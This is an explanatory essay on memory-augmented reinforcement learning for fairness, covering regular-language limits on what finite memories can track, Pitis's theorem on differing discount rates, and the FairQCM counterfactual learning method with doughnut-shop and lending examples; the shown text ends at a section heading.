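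Scoring each moment separately doesn't always solve this. Suppose the final score is minus the largest lead at any time. Two people are level with one step left, and the agent can either create a lead of 10 for certain or take a 40% risk of a lead of 20. If they have always been level, the gamble is better because the expected largest lead is 8 instead of 10. If one of them has already led by 10, the safe action is better because it keeps the largest lead at 10, while the gamble raises its expected value to 14.

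Alamdari and colleagues give conditions that rule out such cases. The scheme must score each moment on its own and add up the scores, and the agent must be able to read both the score and the filter from the augmented state. Each step then brings an ordinary reward:

R(s′, m′) = W( U(s′, m′) ) · B(s′, m′)

Steps that fail the filter bring no reward, so the rewards add up to the fairness score. Some Markovian policy over the augmented states is then optimal, although it may also have to depend on the step number if the process has a fixed end. The scores can be discounted if the assessor judges every step. When the filter skips steps, Alamdari and colleagues require an undiscounted sum over a fixed number of steps, because otherwise the scheme would discount once per review and the decision process once per step.

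These conditions require only that the agent can work out the welfare score from its memory, not everyone's full status, so a smaller memory may be enough. But the memory must also contain enough information for the agent to update it. An agent that remembers only that the gap between two groups is 3 can't tell whether the next loan to group A will shrink the gap to 2 or widen it to 4, so it also has to remember which group is ahead.

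### Automata and regular languages

The theory of computation describes precisely what a fixed amount of memory can track. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. It has finitely many states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. Its designer picks a starting state and marks some states as accepting. The automaton accepts a string if it is in an accepting state when the string ends, and rejects it otherwise.

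A history of doughnuts given to two children, A and B, can be written as a string such as ABBA, where each letter shows who got the next doughnut. A two-state automaton can check whether A has had an even number by switching states at every A and ignoring every B. In general, each symbol has to record both the action and the state of the environment that followed, because a delivery may fail.

In this theory, a language is any set of strings. It is regular if some finite automaton accepts exactly the strings in it or, equivalently, if a regular expression can describe it. A regular expression is a formula that builds strings from symbols by putting them in sequence, choosing between alternatives and repeating a part any number of times. For example, (AB)* describes the histories in which the adult gives the children doughnuts in strict rotation, starting with A and finishing with B. An automaton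 for this language needs three states: an accepting state for when A is next, one for when B is next, and one for when the adult has broken the pattern.

### What a finite memory can track

Alamdari and colleagues call a status function value-regular if it has finitely many possible values and the histories that produce each value form a regular language. They proved that a finite memory can make the status readable from the augmented state exactly when the function is value-regular.

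Value-regularity is sufficient because the agent's memory can be built from automata. For each possible value of the status function, there is an automaton that accepts only the histories with that value. The agent runs all of these automata side by side, and its memory is the list of their current states. Every history has exactly one value, so exactly one automaton is in an accepting state at any time, and that automaton gives the status.

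Suppose the status records only whether each of two children, A and B, has had a doughnut. Its four possible values are "neither", "only A", "only B" and "both". The automaton for "neither" needs two states, those for "only A" and "only B" need three each, and the one for "both" needs four. Together they have 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations of states, but only four of these can occur, one for each value. The construction proves that a finite memory exists, but a sensible designer would just store two bits, one for each child.

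The proof in the other direction turns a working memory into automata. The states of each automaton are the augmented states. It starts in ⟨s₀, m₀⟩, where s₀ is the initial state, and on reading action *a* and next state s′ it moves from ⟨s, m⟩ to ⟨s′, μ(m, a, s′)⟩. The accepting states of the automaton for a given value are the augmented states in which the status has that value. There are finitely many augmented states, so the status takes finitely many values, each with its own automaton.

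Reward machines have the same limit. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that one can express a history-dependent reward only if a finite set of regular expressions can distinguish the histories that matter.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classical result from around 1958, gives the size of the smallest memory, which these theorems don't. *Limitations of Finite Automata* (Poremba and Bun, 2026) explains it using distinguishable strings. Two strings are distinguishable if some continuation, added to both, makes the automaton's correct answers differ. An automaton must be in different states after any two distinguishable strings, so it needs at least as many states as there are strings in the largest set whose members are all distinguishable from one another. That many states are also enough. The same reasoning works for a memory that has to report one of several values, if the visible state never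 changes.

### Some counters fit and others do not

If fairness is reviewed at every p-th step, the agent needs to count only the steps since the last review, so a counter that runs from 0 to p − 1 and restarts is enough. Harvey Mudd College's *Nonregular Languages* makes the same point about strings whose length is a multiple of three. An agent that makes one decision a day and faces a review every 30 days needs 30 memory states to track when reviews are due, however many years it runs. If each review also considers only what people have received since the last one, the tallies of what they received restart too, and the whole memory stays finite.

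A limit on the lead is also regular. Suppose neither of two children may ever be more than three doughnuts ahead. The memory needs eight states, one for each lead from −3 to 3 and one for "rule broken". For a limit of k, it needs 2k + 2 states.

However, it matters where the cap is applied. Suppose the status function reports the true lead, except that it reports any lead above three as three. It has only seven possible values, but no finite memory can track it. If A is ten doughnuts ahead in one history and eleven ahead in another, the report is three in both. After B gets ten more doughnuts, the correct reports are zero and one, so the memory must have distinguished the two histories. A counter that stops at three is finite, but it measures something else. If A gets ten doughnuts and B then gets three, the counter shows the children as level although A is still seven ahead. This might be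 acceptable as a rule for disregarding old advantages, but a designer should choose it deliberately.

Exact equality over an unlimited run is the clearest case that no finite memory can handle, even though the status has only two values, "equal" and "not equal". The proof follows one of Poremba and Bun's examples. Suppose a memory with N states could track whether A and B have had equal numbers of doughnuts in the room with only one visible state. Among the N + 1 histories in which A gets 0, 1, 2, …, N doughnuts and B gets none, two, with i and j doughnuts for A, must leave the memory in the same state, because it has only N states. If B then gets i doughnuts in both histories, the children are equal in the first and unequal in the second. But the memory has received the same updates from the same state, so it gives the same answer for both, and one of those answers must be wrong.

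An agent can treat two children equally without unlimited memory, since taking turns requires only remembering who had the last doughnut. The theorem requires the memory to give the right status after every possible history, including those a fair agent would never produce. An auditor who checks other people's decisions needs such a memory, but an agent in full control does not. An agent with limited control is somewhere in between. If A stays away for a month while B keeps coming for doughnuts, B's lead can grow throughout that month.

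### More powerful memories

One way past the limit is to give the automaton counters. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) uses a task in which an agent sees the letter A an unpredictable number of times, then a B, and must then see C as many times as it saw A. An ordinary reward machine cannot express this task, but the paper's machine does so with two working states and one counter, which goes up with each A and down with each C. With two counters, such a machine can in principle make any distinction between histories that a computer program can. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a language with built-in memory for the same purpose.

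A machine with counters can be simple to write down and still give the agent a lot to learn, because every value of every counter creates a different augmented state. Bester and colleagues keep the number of states finite by fixing the maximum length of a run, which limits how high each counter can go.

In their 2026 paper on steering existing policies, Siddique and colleagues add running totals to the state. These totals are real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible memory states, and this is not a memory augmentation in the Toronto sense.

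### With a fixed horizon, everything is finite but grows

If the process has to stop after T steps, it has only finitely many possible histories. Every finite set of strings is regular, so a finite memory can track any status function. Alamdari and colleagues rely on this when they say that an agent can store totals in practice, because it may not run long enough for the limits to matter.

The memory can still be large. If n people share at most T doughnuts, the number of possible tallies is

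(T + n)! / (T! · n!)

With three people and at most 12 doughnuts, there are 15! / (12! · 3!) = 455 possible tallies. Alamdari and colleagues used this size in their smaller experiment, where each customer may or may not be at the counter. That gives 2³ = 8 visible states and up to 455 × 8 = 3,640 augmented states. Their larger experiment has five customers and 100 doughnuts, which allows about 97 million tallies and up to about 3 billion augmented states.

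A tally is still far smaller than the history. Three people can receive 12 doughnuts in 531,441 orders, but these lead to only 91 final tallies, because a tally ignores the order. If the status is each person's discounted return, this advantage can disappear. With a discount factor of 0.9, every order gives a different set of returns, so an exact memory would have to distinguish all 531,441. An agent could round the returns, but this would introduce small errors. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* proposes giving benefits less weight as they age, which keeps each total within a fixed range.

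### Remembering only the differences

A designer can also shrink the memory by leaving out whatever the measure of fairness doesn't need. Alamdari and colleagues compare three memories. The full memory keeps every count, Min subtracts the lowest count from all of them, and Reset sets all the counts to zero whenever they are equal. The table shows what each memory holds as the agent hands out six doughnuts among A, B and C.

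| Doughnut goes to | Full | Min | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| B | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
| C | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 1, 1 |
| B | 2, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 2, 1 |
| C | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Both compressed memories preserve all the differences between people, because each subtracts the same number from everyone. With three people and at most 12 doughnuts, Min reduces the 455 possible tallies to 235. Reset reduces them only to 451, because it only merges (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) and (4, 4, 4) with (0, 0, 0).

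How much memory Reset saves depends on how the agent behaves. If the agent gives out the 12 doughnuts in strict rotation, the full memory passes through 13 different tallies, while Min and Reset both cycle through the same three. Over an unlimited run, both Min and Reset have infinitely many possible tallies, because one person's lead can grow without limit. If the agent must report at every step of such a run whether everyone has had the same number, no memory smaller than Min is enough, because for any two histories with different leads, some continuation makes everyone equal in one but not the other.

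Differences are all that the lending experiment needs. Its fairness score at each step is

W = −| loans to group A − loans to group B |

and the memory is the lead of whichever group is ahead. With one loan per step over 40 steps, there are 861 possible pairs of group totals but only 81 possible leads. The designer has to add up each group's loans before subtracting the minimum, as Alamdari and colleagues do. Suppose group A has one member, group B has two, and each person has had three loans. The gap between the groups is three. Subtracting three from each person's count would leave only zeros and hide the gap.

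Nash welfare depends on how many doughnuts each person has, as well as on the difference between them. Suppose A has 3 doughnuts and B has 1, and the agent can give either one more to B or two more to A. Helping B gives a product of 3 × 2 = 6, and helping A gives 5 × 1 = 5, so B should get the doughnut. If they have 13 and 11 instead, helping B gives 13 × 12 = 156 and helping A gives 15 × 11 = 165, so A should get the two doughnuts. Min stores (2, 0) in both cases, so an agent that relies on Min must choose wrongly in one of the two cases.

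For some other measures, the agent can no longer work out the score but can still find the best action. Adding ten doughnuts to everyone's count raises the lowest count by ten, whatever happens next, so it doesn't change which action is best. The same holds for the Gini function, where the score rises by ten times the sum of the weights. The table assumes that the scheme adds the scores from different moments.

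| Measure | Can the agent read the score from the differences? | Can it still find the best action? |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between two people | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest count | No | Yes |
| Gini function | No | Yes |
| Nash product | No | Not always |

In Alamdari and colleagues' doughnut shop, the loss mainly affects the reward. The server hands out one doughnut at a time, and it is sensible to serve whoever at the counter has had the fewest, however many doughnuts have already been handed out. But the reward for a doughnut that isn't wasted is the sum of the logarithms of each customer's count plus one, which depends on the actual counts. If one customer has had one doughnut and the other four have had none, the reward is about 0.7. If the first has had 11 and the others 10 each, it is about 12.1. Min stores (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) in both cases, so a learning agent gets very different rewards in what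 looks like the same state.

An agent with a clock can sometimes work out the full counts from the differences. If three children have eaten 13 doughnuts and Min stores (1, 0, 0), the remaining 12 must be split equally, so the counts are 5, 4 and 4. This doesn't work in the doughnut shop, because a doughnut goes to waste when the server picks an absent customer, so the number baked can exceed the number eaten. The agent would need a separate count of doughnuts eaten. It would save no memory, because that count and the differences together contain the same information as the full tally.

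## What if the people affected discount the future at different rates?

If everyone discounts the future at the same rate, a utilitarian planner, who adds up everyone's returns, can usually manage without memory. For a sum, expected welfare equals the welfare of expected returns, and some Markovian policy is always among the best. Silviu Pitis argued in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) that if people's rates differ, even a plain sum requires an agent to keep track of the past. A discussion with Elliot Creager, who co-wrote *Remembering to Be Fair*, prompted part of the paper.

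### The procrastinator

Pitis's example is about one person with two goals, but the goals could also belong to two people. Each day the person either plays or works. A day of play is worth 0.5 and has a discount factor of 0.5, so play tomorrow is worth 0.25 today. A day of work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9, so work tomorrow is worth 0.27 today. The value of a plan is the discounted total for play plus the discounted total for work.

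| Plan | Value of play | Value of work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the person forgets having played and weighs the goals from scratch the next morning, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3. This happens every day, so the person never works, which is the worst plan in the table.

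A lottery cannot replace memory here. Someone who plays with probability p every day gets p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3, which is never more than 3. The memoryless twin from the 2020 theorem matches how often the original policy takes each action, with later steps discounted by a single factor. Under the best plan, play accounts for half of the discounted days if the factor is 0.5, but a tenth if it is 0.9. A memoryless policy that plays with the same probability every day cannot match both shares.

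### The axioms and the theorem

Pitis derived a general result from a few axioms about how to rank prospects. A prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. In plain words, the axioms are:

- Rational choice under uncertainty: the ranking is complete and has no cycles, and it doesn't jump when probabilities change slightly. If X is better than Y, then a lottery with some chance of X is better than the same lottery with Y in its place (this last part is called independence).
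- Dynamic consistency: the plan that looks best today for tomorrow still looks best tomorrow.
- Pareto indifference: if every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
- Technical conditions: the method must work for any combination of individual preferences, and each individual's preferences must be able to affect the result.

Individuals have to satisfy the first two axioms as well. The first and third together lead to a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955, which requires the group's value to be a weighted sum of the individual values:

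V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

The constant c and the weights are the same in every state and for every policy. The first two axioms give the usual recursive form, in which a plan's value is the current reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows.

Pitis proved that no group ranking can satisfy all of the axioms if individuals may have different discount factors. The proof compares two plans that begin with the same action and differ only afterwards. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between the two continuations for persons 1 and 2, as they would judge them after the first action. Seen from today, each person discounts the difference by their own factor, so for the group it is

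w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

The group must also have a discount factor γ of its own, which gives the same difference as

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

Now suppose person 2 is indifferent between the two continuations and person 1 is not. We can construct such continuations by mixing a plan that person 2 likes with one that person 2 dislikes, in the right proportions. Then D₂ is zero, and the two expressions are equal only if γ₁ = γ. Swapping the two people gives γ₂ = γ, so everyone must have the same discount factor.

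For the procrastinator, playing instead of working tomorrow will be worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 when tomorrow comes, but today it is worth 0.25 − 0.27 = −0.02. These values have opposite signs, so no positive discount factor can turn one into the other.

### What the extra memory tracks

Pitis's solution is to let the weights depend on the history. The state gains one number, y, for each objective. It starts at 1, and after every action the agent updates it:

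y_i ← y_i · γ_i / γ

The current weight of objective *i* is its initial weight times y_i, which measures how much the objective has been discounted since the start, relative to the group's discount factor.

With γ = 0.9, the procrastinator's weight for work stays at 1, while the weight for play shrinks to five-ninths of its previous value each day. Play is worth 0.5 on the first day, 0.28 on the second and 0.15 on the third, and work is always worth 0.3. So the person plays once and then works forever, for a total of 3.20. Pitis leaves the choice of γ open. That choice doesn't affect these decisions because they depend only on the ratio of the weights, so for two objectives it would be enough to track that ratio.

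This memory does not record what anyone has received. If the discount factors are constant, the numbers depend only on how many steps have passed, so a clock would work as well. A vaccine programme that relied on this memory alone would treat a country that had waited a year for its first dose the same as one with full supplies. Pitis also allows discount factors that vary with the state and action. A clock may not be enough then, but the memory is still not a tally of benefits.

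Parts of this were already known. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, had derived the same shifting weights for a group that shares a stream of consumption. In operations research, *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* showed that when a problem adds up rewards with different discount factors, every memoryless policy may fall well short of the best. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, explain that adding a step counter to the state turns this into a standard problem with one discount factor.

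*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) is the most substantial extension since Pitis's paper. It gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a hotel together and each earn $3 million a year from it. They can expand it at a one-time cost of $1 million each, after which each earns $6 million a year. Their rewards are identical, but Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3. The table gives the discounted values in millions of dollars.

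| When they expand | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| After one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| After two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| After three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but waiting exactly two years gives the highest sum. Without a clock, the agent can at best use a lottery. Expanding with probability 1/4 each year is worth 13.67. (The paper gives 1/4 as the probability of waiting, but its figure is correct for the probability of expanding.)

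Bahmani and colleagues proved that a step counter is always enough to maximise the sum. After some number of steps, the agent can stop counting and follow the policy that is best for the most patient person, using the others' preferences only to break ties. An efficient algorithm finds the whole policy unless two discount factors are extremely close. Finding the best policy without a counter is NP-hard, so a designer who rules out memory for simplicity faces a harder problem and gets a worse result.

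### Commitment and historical discounting

Under dynamic consistency, the preferences at the first step determine everything that follows. Pitis objects that people should not have to carry out their ancestors' preferences forever. Including every later generation in one weighted sum would not help much. If there are infinitely many generations, their weights must add up to a finite total, so a finite number of the earliest generations would decide almost everything.

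He proposes two compromises. The simpler one, N-step commitment, resets all the numbers to 1 every N steps, so each block of N steps has its own first day. The procrastinator then plays once every N days. Judged from the first day, this is worth 3.04 if N is 10 and 3.19 if N is 30, compared with a maximum of 3.20. The loss is small because the first day's preferences give little weight to the distant future.

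The other compromise, historical discounting, blends the old weights with fresh ones at every step:

y_i ← η · (y_i · γ_i / γ) + (1 − η) · w_i

Here w_i is the weight that the current generation would choose, and η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the first generation decides everything, and with η = 0 each generation starts afresh. If the procrastinator's preferences never change and γ is 0.9, any η above 0.9 leads to one day of play and then permanent work. With η between 0.6 and 0.9 the person plays for more days before starting work, and with η at 0.6 or below the person never starts.

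The method is more useful when preferences change. Pitis supposes that over the first ten days the person gradually loses interest in constant play and comes to value one day of play in every ten. He works out the best behaviour for several values of η.

| η | What the person does | Value judged from the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
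| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then works for ever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.98, the first generation gets nearly everything it wanted, and later generations still eventually get what they want. But the first generation would have preferred permanent work, so its plan for the distant future is not carried out. To that extent, historical discounting gives up dynamic consistency. It also discounts old preferences rather than old benefits, so it shares influence over decisions between generations without evening out what they receive.

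### Must a group stick to its first plan?

Economists had argued over dynamic consistency before Pitis. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that if people's time preferences differ at all, any efficient, non-dictatorial way of combining them is inconsistent over time. Millner and Heal replied that this result depends on a hidden assumption that the group ranks future plans in the same way at every date. A group whose members have different discount factors can be consistent, but only if it changes how it ranks plans from one date to the next.

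Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each twin half. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent most of her share and patient Bertha has saved. A planner who uses the same ranking at every date ignores the past and divides the remaining money equally again, at Bertha's expense. Most people would find this unfair, which supports consistency when the same people are present throughout. For a country whose successive generations share an oil field, Millner and Heal think an unchanging ranking better describes how each generation would decide, but they don't claim it would be right.

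Consistency can be harsh even within a fixed group. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) explains that the most patient person eventually dominates any weighted sum. Suppose Alice and Bob have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, share a fresh cake every day, and value their shares by the logarithm. If their weights are equal at the start, Bob gets half of the first cake, 36% of the second, 9% of the fifth and 0.3% of the eleventh. Giving Bob more weight at the start would only delay this. On the eleventh day he is as hungry as Alice, even if he cared little about that day when the plan began. With historical discounting at η = 0.95 and γ = 0.9, his share would level off at just under 10%.

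Another option is to keep the weights equal every day and choose the best plan that the planner's later selves will follow. Pakhnin reports that if people differ only in their discount factors, such a planner gives everyone the same consumption at every date. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026) also allows inconsistency and studies an equilibrium for a company whose shareholders discount dividends at different rates. But the procrastinator can predict tomorrow's play and still do nothing today to prevent it, so foresight alone doesn't help. Inconsistency therefore does serious damage in Pitis's example but leads to an equal split in the cake example.

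The theorem also assumes that each individual is consistent, and people often are not. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) gives an example in which someone at home assigns a value of 1 to buying a gym membership and exercising, and 0 to staying at home. Once they have the membership, they value exercising at −1 and going home at 0, so they go home. If such a person is one of the stakeholders, a designer must first decide which of that person's preferences to count.

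### Can a weighted sum be fair?

Harsanyi's theorem is a bigger obstacle for anyone who cares about equality. A sum with equal weights gives the same score whether three children get 8 doughnuts each or one child gets all 24, and unequal weights only favour one child over another. The fairness measures discussed so far avoid the theorem because each violates one of its premises.

Under independence, a lottery can't be better than both of its possible results. The welfare of expected returns violates this because, as in Diamond's example, it ranks a coin toss for a single doughnut above giving the doughnut to either person outright.

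Expected welfare violates Pareto indifference when welfare is the smaller of two people's totals. Suppose one coin toss gives A and B a doughnut each or leaves both with nothing, and another gives a doughnut to just one of them. Each person has a 50% chance of a doughnut either way and so is indifferent between the tosses. But expected welfare is 1/2 for the first toss and 0 for the second.

Anyone who accepts either of these measures must therefore reject a premise of Pitis's theorem, so the theorem has little bearing on fairness as they understand it. Its main contribution is to show that a utilitarian agent may also need to track the past. Klassen and colleagues cite it as one of several ways time complicates serving people who want different things.

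Requirements about time can even lead to a rule other than adding up people's values. Pakhnin describes a 2018 result by Christopher Chambers and Federico Echenique for a group that shares its consumption. If the group must respect unanimous preferences, and delaying two plans equally must not change their ranking, then it has to use the Rawlsian minimum, judging each plan by its discounted value to the person who values it least.

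### One rate for everyone

The conflict would disappear if everyone had to use the same discount factor. Pitis raises this possibility but leaves the question open. Harsanyi's theorem already requires everyone to use the same probabilities, so one might also look for an "objective" rate of time preference.

In his own example, a day of play is worth more than a day of work on every date under any shared discount factor, so the best plan is to play for ever. The agent would be consistent, but it would follow the plan that scores 1.00 by the original preferences. A shared rate would also overrule many people. Pakhnin cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries in which 86.5% of the variation in patience was between people in the same country, so even a separate rate for each country would fit its citizens badly.

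A better argument for a single rate appeals to future generations. In Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke's work, as Pakhnin summarises it, the planner must follow a unanimous preference only when all current and future generations share it. If people differ only in patience, the planner can then use a single discount factor without ignoring anyone, provided it is higher than the least patient person's. But many discount factors meet this condition, and the result doesn't determine which to choose.

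A group could vote, but votes between complete plans can cycle, with each plan losing to another, because patient and impatient people may vote together against those in the middle. If each person instead nominates the plan that is best for them, the plan of the person with the median discount factor beats every other nominee. For a single user, *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) suggests learning policies for a range of discount factors at once and letting the user compare them before choosing. Neither method would find the best plan for the hotel, which is to wait two years before expanding. Alice would nominate expanding at once, Bob would nominate never expanding, and no shared discount factor makes the two-year wait better than both.

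## How can an agent learn a fair policy with memory, and how well does it work?

Someone who knows the rewards and probabilities can calculate the best policy for the hotel or the delivery robot, but a reinforcement learning agent has to find it by trial and error. Adding memory slows learning, because the agent must learn what to do in every combination of visible state and memory. Alamdari and colleagues designed Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories (FairQCM) to reduce this slowdown.

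### Q-learning with a tally

FairQCM builds on Q-learning, a standard method that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(x, a), for every state x and action *a*. This number is its estimate of the discounted return from taking action *a* in state x and then acting as well as possible. Suppose the agent takes action *a* in state x, receives a reward r and arrives in state x′. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards a new target:

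Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α · [ r + γ · (highest Q in x′) − Q(x, a) ]

The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, in case an action it has rarely tried is better than its estimate suggests.

If the agent has a memory, x is the augmented state. Suppose customers A, B and C are all at a doughnut shop's counter and the tally is (1, 0, 0), because A has had one doughnut. The agent serves B, so the tally becomes (1, 1, 0), and all three customers are at the counter again for the next doughnut. The reward, the sum of the logarithms of each count plus one, is ln 2 + ln 2 + ln 1 = 1.39. If the old estimate for serving B was 10, the highest estimate in the new state is 12, γ is 0.99 and α is 0.1, then the target is 1.39 + 0.99 × 12 = 13.27, and the estimate rises from 10 to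 10.33.

When an agent using ordinary Q-learning serves B at a tally of (1, 0, 0), it learns a little about serving B at that tally but nothing about serving B at (2, 1, 2), even though customers come and go in the same way in both cases.

### Learning from memories the agent did not have

FairQCM fills this gap by calculating what would have happened if the memory had been different. Each step goes as follows:

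1. The learner picks some other memory states that the agent could have been in.
2. The agent acts and observes the next visible state.
3. For each memory state it picked, the learner uses the memory's update rule to find the next memory state, and the welfare function to find the reward.
4. The learner applies the Q-learning update to the real experience and to each of these counterfactual ones.

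In their small test with three customers, Alamdari and colleagues picked tallies in which every customer had one or two more doughnuts than in the real tally. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 counterfactual experiences per step. The table shows three of them for the step in which the agent serves B.

| Tally before | Tally after | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 (real) | 1, 1, 0 | 1.39 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 2.89 |
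| 2, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 3.30 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 2 | 3.87 |

If the estimate for serving B at (2, 1, 2) was 20 and the highest estimate at (2, 2, 2) is 21, the target is 3.30 + 0.99 × 21 = 24.09, and the estimate rises to 20.41. Serving one real doughnut has improved the estimates for nine tallies.

Because of how the tallies are picked, every counterfactual tally gives everyone at least one doughnut, so the agent learns what to do when somebody has had none only from real experience. This does little harm, because every run starts with all the counts at zero. Near the end of a 12-doughnut run in which nothing has gone to waste, every counterfactual tally also contains at least 12 doughnuts, and the agent never has to make a decision with a tally that high. These unreachable tallies do little harm either, because they only waste some computing time.

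The method assumes that the memory does not affect the world. The next customers to arrive must be the same whether the tally was (1, 0, 0) or (2, 1, 2). This assumption fails if people stop coming after the agent has passed them over several times, as loan applicants do in Palit and colleagues' simulator. The designer would then have to include people's discouragement in the visible state.

The learner must also know the memory's update rule and the welfare function. If outside feedback, such as complaints, were its only measure of how fair it had been, it couldn't calculate the reward for a tally that never occurred.

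Alamdari and colleagues adapted the method from work on reward machines by Toro Icarte, Klassen and others. In the coffee example, an agent that walks into the office without coffee receives no reward. But the learning algorithm has access to the reward machine's rules, so it can calculate that the same step would have been rewarded if the machine had been in its second state. The agent therefore learns the way to the office before it has delivered any coffee. FairQCM replaces the states of the reward machine with the states of a fairness memory.

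### Why the learner picks the memories first

The learner has to pick the counterfactual memories before it sees the outcome of its action. Otherwise, as Alamdari and colleagues explain in a footnote, it might create counterfactual experiences only after winning a lottery, which would make winning seem more likely than it is.

The error can be large, as the delivery robot shows. Suppose the robot has tried ten times to deliver a doughnut to B after serving A, and succeeded five times. It has also tried 20 times to reach B when nobody had been served, and succeeded ten times. If the learner reuses all 20 of those attempts for the memory "A served", it counts 15 successes in 30 attempts, which gives the correct rate of one half. If it reuses only the ten successes, it counts 15 successes in 20 attempts and overestimates the rate as three quarters.

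With this precaution, Alamdari and colleagues proved that the table version of FairQCM converges with probability 1 to the correct values, which yield an optimal policy. Most of the proof carries over from the one that Watkins and Peter Dayan published for ordinary Q-learning in 1992. It assumes that:

- The numbers of visible states and memory states are finite.
- The aim is to maximise a discounted sum of welfare scores over an unending run, with γ below 1, and the agent can read each score from the augmented state.
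- For every augmented state and action, the learning rates over all updates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number.

The last condition requires the learner to keep updating every estimate forever, in smaller and smaller steps. A rate of 1/2 at the first update, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on meets this condition, because the rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to about 0.64. Counterfactual updates count too, so the agent doesn't have to actually reach every memory state.

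The theorem has limited practical value. It shows that counterfactual experiences do no harm in the long run, but not that they speed up learning, since ordinary Q-learning has the same guarantee under the same conditions. The theorem also doesn't cover the experiments. The small test used a fixed learning rate of 0.1 at every step, so the squares of the learning rates add up to infinity and the estimates can keep fluctuating forever when outcomes are random. The proof doesn't extend to the larger tests, which used neural networks instead of tables.

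### The doughnut shop

In the main experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of its five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8 at every step. The server picks one customer. If that customer is absent, the doughnut goes to waste and the reward is zero. Otherwise, the reward is the logarithmic version of the Nash welfare in the worked example. With five customers, FairQCM creates up to 2⁵ = 32 counterfactual experiences per step.

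The agents are deep Q-networks because a table would be too large. Each is a small neural network that takes the augmented state as input and outputs an estimate for every action. The learner stores recent experiences in a replay buffer and trains the network on random batches from it. FairQCM also adds its counterfactual experiences to the buffer.

Alamdari and colleagues compared FairQCM with four other learning agents. Three used memories based on counts. Full keeps every count, Min subtracts the lowest count from all of them, and Reset returns them to zero whenever they are equal. The fourth agent was a recurrent network, which passes a list of 256 numbers from one step to the next and must learn what to record in them. They also tested two fixed rules, one that picks customers in turn and one that picks them at random. FairQCM kept the full counts, so Full is the closest comparison.

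Each agent trained ten times, for 1,000 runs of the shop each time. FairQCM reached the highest accumulated Nash welfare of the learning agents. The recurrent network did better than some of the agents with ready-made memories, and it stopped wasting doughnuts sooner.

Every learning agent had a memory, so the experiment compares kinds of memory and ways of training but doesn't measure the benefit of having a memory. One can calculate from the shop's settings that this benefit must be small there.

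| Rule for picking a customer | Expected total reward over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | about 790 |
| Anyone at the counter, at random | about 1,083 |
| Perfectly even split throughout | 1,104 |

The second rule needs no memory, yet it comes within 2% of the best possible total because the score uses logarithms, which grow slowly once customers have many doughnuts. If two customers have 24 and 16 doughnuts instead of 20 each, their combined score falls only from 6.09 to 6.05. The agents were trained with a discount factor of 0.95, which gives more weight to the early steps, when each doughnut changes the score more. Even with this discounting, the second rule reaches about 95% of the maximum.

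More than nine-tenths of the possible improvement over random choice therefore comes from not giving doughnuts to absent customers, which the agent can do just by looking at the counter. An agent could rank high in this test without learning to be even-handed, which may be why the recurrent network did well.

Counterfactual experiences are also a good way to learn to avoid waste. Serving an absent customer is a mistake whatever the tally, and FairQCM learns this for up to 33 tallies at once, while Full has to generalise from one. So the experiment supports the claim that FairQCM learns faster, but it is weak evidence about fairness.

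### The lending simulation

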